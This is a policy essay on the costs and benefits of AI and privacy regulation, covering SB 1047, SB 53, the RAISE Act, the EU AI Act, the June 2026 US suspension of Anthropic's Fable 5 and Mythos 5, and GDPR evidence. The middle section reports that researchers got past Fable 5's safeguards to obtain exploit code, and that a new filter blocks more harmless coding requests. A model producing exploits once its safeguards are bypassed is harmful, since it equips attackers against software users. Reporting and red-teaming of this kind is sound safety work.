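Lawmakers have tried several levels of caution in the four measures below. Three are law, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the other, SB 1047, in September 2024. All four identify the most capable models mainly by the number of calculations used to train them.

| Measure | Who is covered | Main duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost above $100 million | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, be able to shut the model down, pay for a yearly outside audit | 10% of the cost of the training computation, 30% for later violations |
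| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; the fullest duties apply above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Models above 10²⁵ operations, unless the company shows they pose no systemic risk | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect it from theft | 3% of worldwide turnover |

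SB 1047 could have delayed releases, because it would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage from an attack on infrastructure. Newsom objected that the bill singled out large, expensive models although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. His objection also applies to SB 53, which he signed a year later, because it uses the same threshold for the number of computing operations used in training. But a company that SB 53 covers by mistake only has to do some extra paperwork, not hold back a model.

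New York made a similar retreat. The legislature's original version of the RAISE Act would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, but lawmakers dropped that ban in negotiations with the governor.

Neither state appears to have measured what its law costs companies, but the burden is probably light. A developer that employed ten people on SB 53 at $300,000 each would spend $3 million a year, or 0.6% of the revenue threshold for the fullest duties. The reduction in risk may also be small. Most leading developers had published safety frameworks before the law required it, so the law mainly makes it harder for them to abandon those promises quietly. There is no good evidence yet that the law has prevented an incident.

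The EU's duties for the most capable models began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Companies whose models were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to make them comply. The best-known official cost estimate covers only "high-risk" systems, a separate category whose rules lawmakers have postponed. In 2021 the Commission expected compliance to cost 6,000 to 7,000 euros for a typical system worth 170,000 euros, plus 3,000 to 7,500 euros for checking it, for a total of 5% to 9% of the price. A bank could easily afford that, but a small supplier with several such systems might not be able to. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties for the most capable models for only four months, so it is too early to look for an effect on accidents or attacks.

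### The American measures of June 2026

American federal policy offers a better test, because for 19 days the government did keep two models off the market.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on early government access to AI models. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorize a licensing system. A draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some in industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

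How much the 30 days set a developer back depends on what it would have done with them. If its engineers are still testing the model, government access need not delay the release. The trigger is narrow, though, and a model with exceptional knowledge of biological viruses but ordinary hacking skills would not meet it.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government went much further. The Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both versions of a new model that Anthropic had released on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of organisations that defend computer networks. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the ban the first known time the United States had used export controls in this way.

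The government's letter gave no details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. An identity check would have kept the models available to Americans, but it would have reduced users' privacy.

The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it find software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that over the next two weeks the company tested eight other models, some much weaker, and all eight could produce the same exploit. The company also reports training a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but stops more harmless coding requests than before. The government lifted the controls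 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Nobody has published an estimate of what the withdrawal cost. Suppose 100 million people would have used Fable 5, and it was worth 50 cents a day more to each of them than the older Claude models, which stayed available. Together they would have lost $950 million over the 19 days. To justify that loss, the withdrawal had to lower the chance of a $100 billion attack by nearly one percentage point.

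If Anthropic's tests are right, it is hard to see how the two-week delay could have prevented an attack, since an attacker could have used any of the eight other models. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it also reports that government researchers tested its old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. The government's case rests on a wider worry. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) explains that officials had grown more concerned since Anthropic warned earlier in the year how good its Mythos model was at finding flaws that hackers could exploit. Two weeks of checking might have uncovered a worse weakness, though it apparently didn't.

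The withdrawal may also have added some danger, because the organisations with access to Mythos 5 were using it for defence and they lost it too. The government approved its return to some American organisations on 26 June, but foreign ones had to wait longer. For example, a flaw that a hospital's software supplier would have found with the model on 15 June could have remained unfixed until someone else found it.

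The lasting benefit may come from Anthropic's later promises to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to quickly report serious ways around those safeguards. Anthropic is also working with other companies on a common scale for rating the severity of such weaknesses. Under the proposed criteria, a workaround would score low for added ability if it got no more out of a model than weaker models already offer. A low score of this kind might have kept Fable 5 on the market.

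On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July it received approval for a broad release, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The Center, a left-leaning think tank, argues that developers can no longer treat the voluntary scheme as voluntary. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same view in June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a post that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

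A licence with published standards would at least let companies plan. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes major uncertainty from case-by-case decisions without clear rules, and the administration has kept secret the framework it reportedly finished in August. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, says officials had dismissed the risks, so they had not hired the experts they needed and ended up with an "almost vibes-based system". If he is right, some of the harm from caution in June was due to officials having prepared too little.

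### What the GDPR cost and what it gained

Italy's data protection authority had tried a similar withdrawal three years earlier. At the end of March 2023, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the work of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. During the block, more Italians used tools to bypass it. In return, users got clearer privacy notices and a way to keep their conversations out of OpenAI's training data.

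The short dip suggests that people adapt quickly to losing a new tool. They may adapt less easily now that they depend on AI for much more of their work.

There is far more evidence on the GDPR as a whole, most of it about costs. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that the law caused about a third of available apps to disappear and halved the arrival of new ones. It estimates that users would lose about a third of the value they got from apps in the long run. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that just after the law took effect, websites shared visitors' data with 15% fewer outside technology companies. Smaller suppliers lost the most, and the market became 17% more concentrated.

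Some of these effects are both costs and benefits. Demirer and colleagues found in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024) that two years after the GDPR took effect, European companies stored 26% less data than comparable American ones. This was a loss for companies that wanted to study their customers, but it also left fewer customer records for thieves to steal.

Estimates of how much people gain from privacy law are much rarer. France's privacy regulator, the CNIL, estimated in 2025 that the duty to report data breaches had prevented between 585 million and 1.4 billion euros of losses from identity theft across the EU. The CNIL enforces the law, so it has a reason to find benefits. But its estimate covers only one duty and one kind of harm, and leaves out what people would pay simply to have fewer companies watching them.

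Nobody can subtract one set of figures from the other, because the app study measures what users would lose from having less choice, while the CNIL measures fraud that did not happen. Neither puts a value on a parent's ability to find out why a tax office suspects her. The evidence shows that a broad privacy law can hurt small companies and new products, but not whether Europeans are better or worse off overall.

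### Measurements that would help

The most useful number for judging a delay is how many more flaws experts find in the extra time. Officials could plant known flaws in a test model and record how many their experts find within 14, 30 and 90 days, the three periods in dispute in 2026. If the experts found 40% of the flaws after 14 days, 60% after 30 and 62% after 90, the last two months would hardly justify the longer delay.

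A health service could measure the benefits lost to a delay by introducing a new AI tool at a randomly chosen half of its hospitals and at the rest six months later. It cannot supply every hospital on the same day anyway, so the comparison would do patients little harm. Before restricting a model, officials should also check whether weaker models can do the same thing. In June, Anthropic's staff completed this check within hours for at least one other company's model.

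Because American states adopt privacy laws at different times, researchers could compare changes in identity theft between states where a new privacy duty has taken effect and states where it has not.

Rules against catastrophes are the hardest to evaluate, because officials hope never to see one. They can count smaller incidents, but even that takes years. Suppose a country has 20 serious AI incidents a year and a new law cuts the number to 15. Because the counts vary by chance, officials would need almost six years of records before the law and another six after it to be reasonably sure of the improvement. By then, companies would be using very different models.
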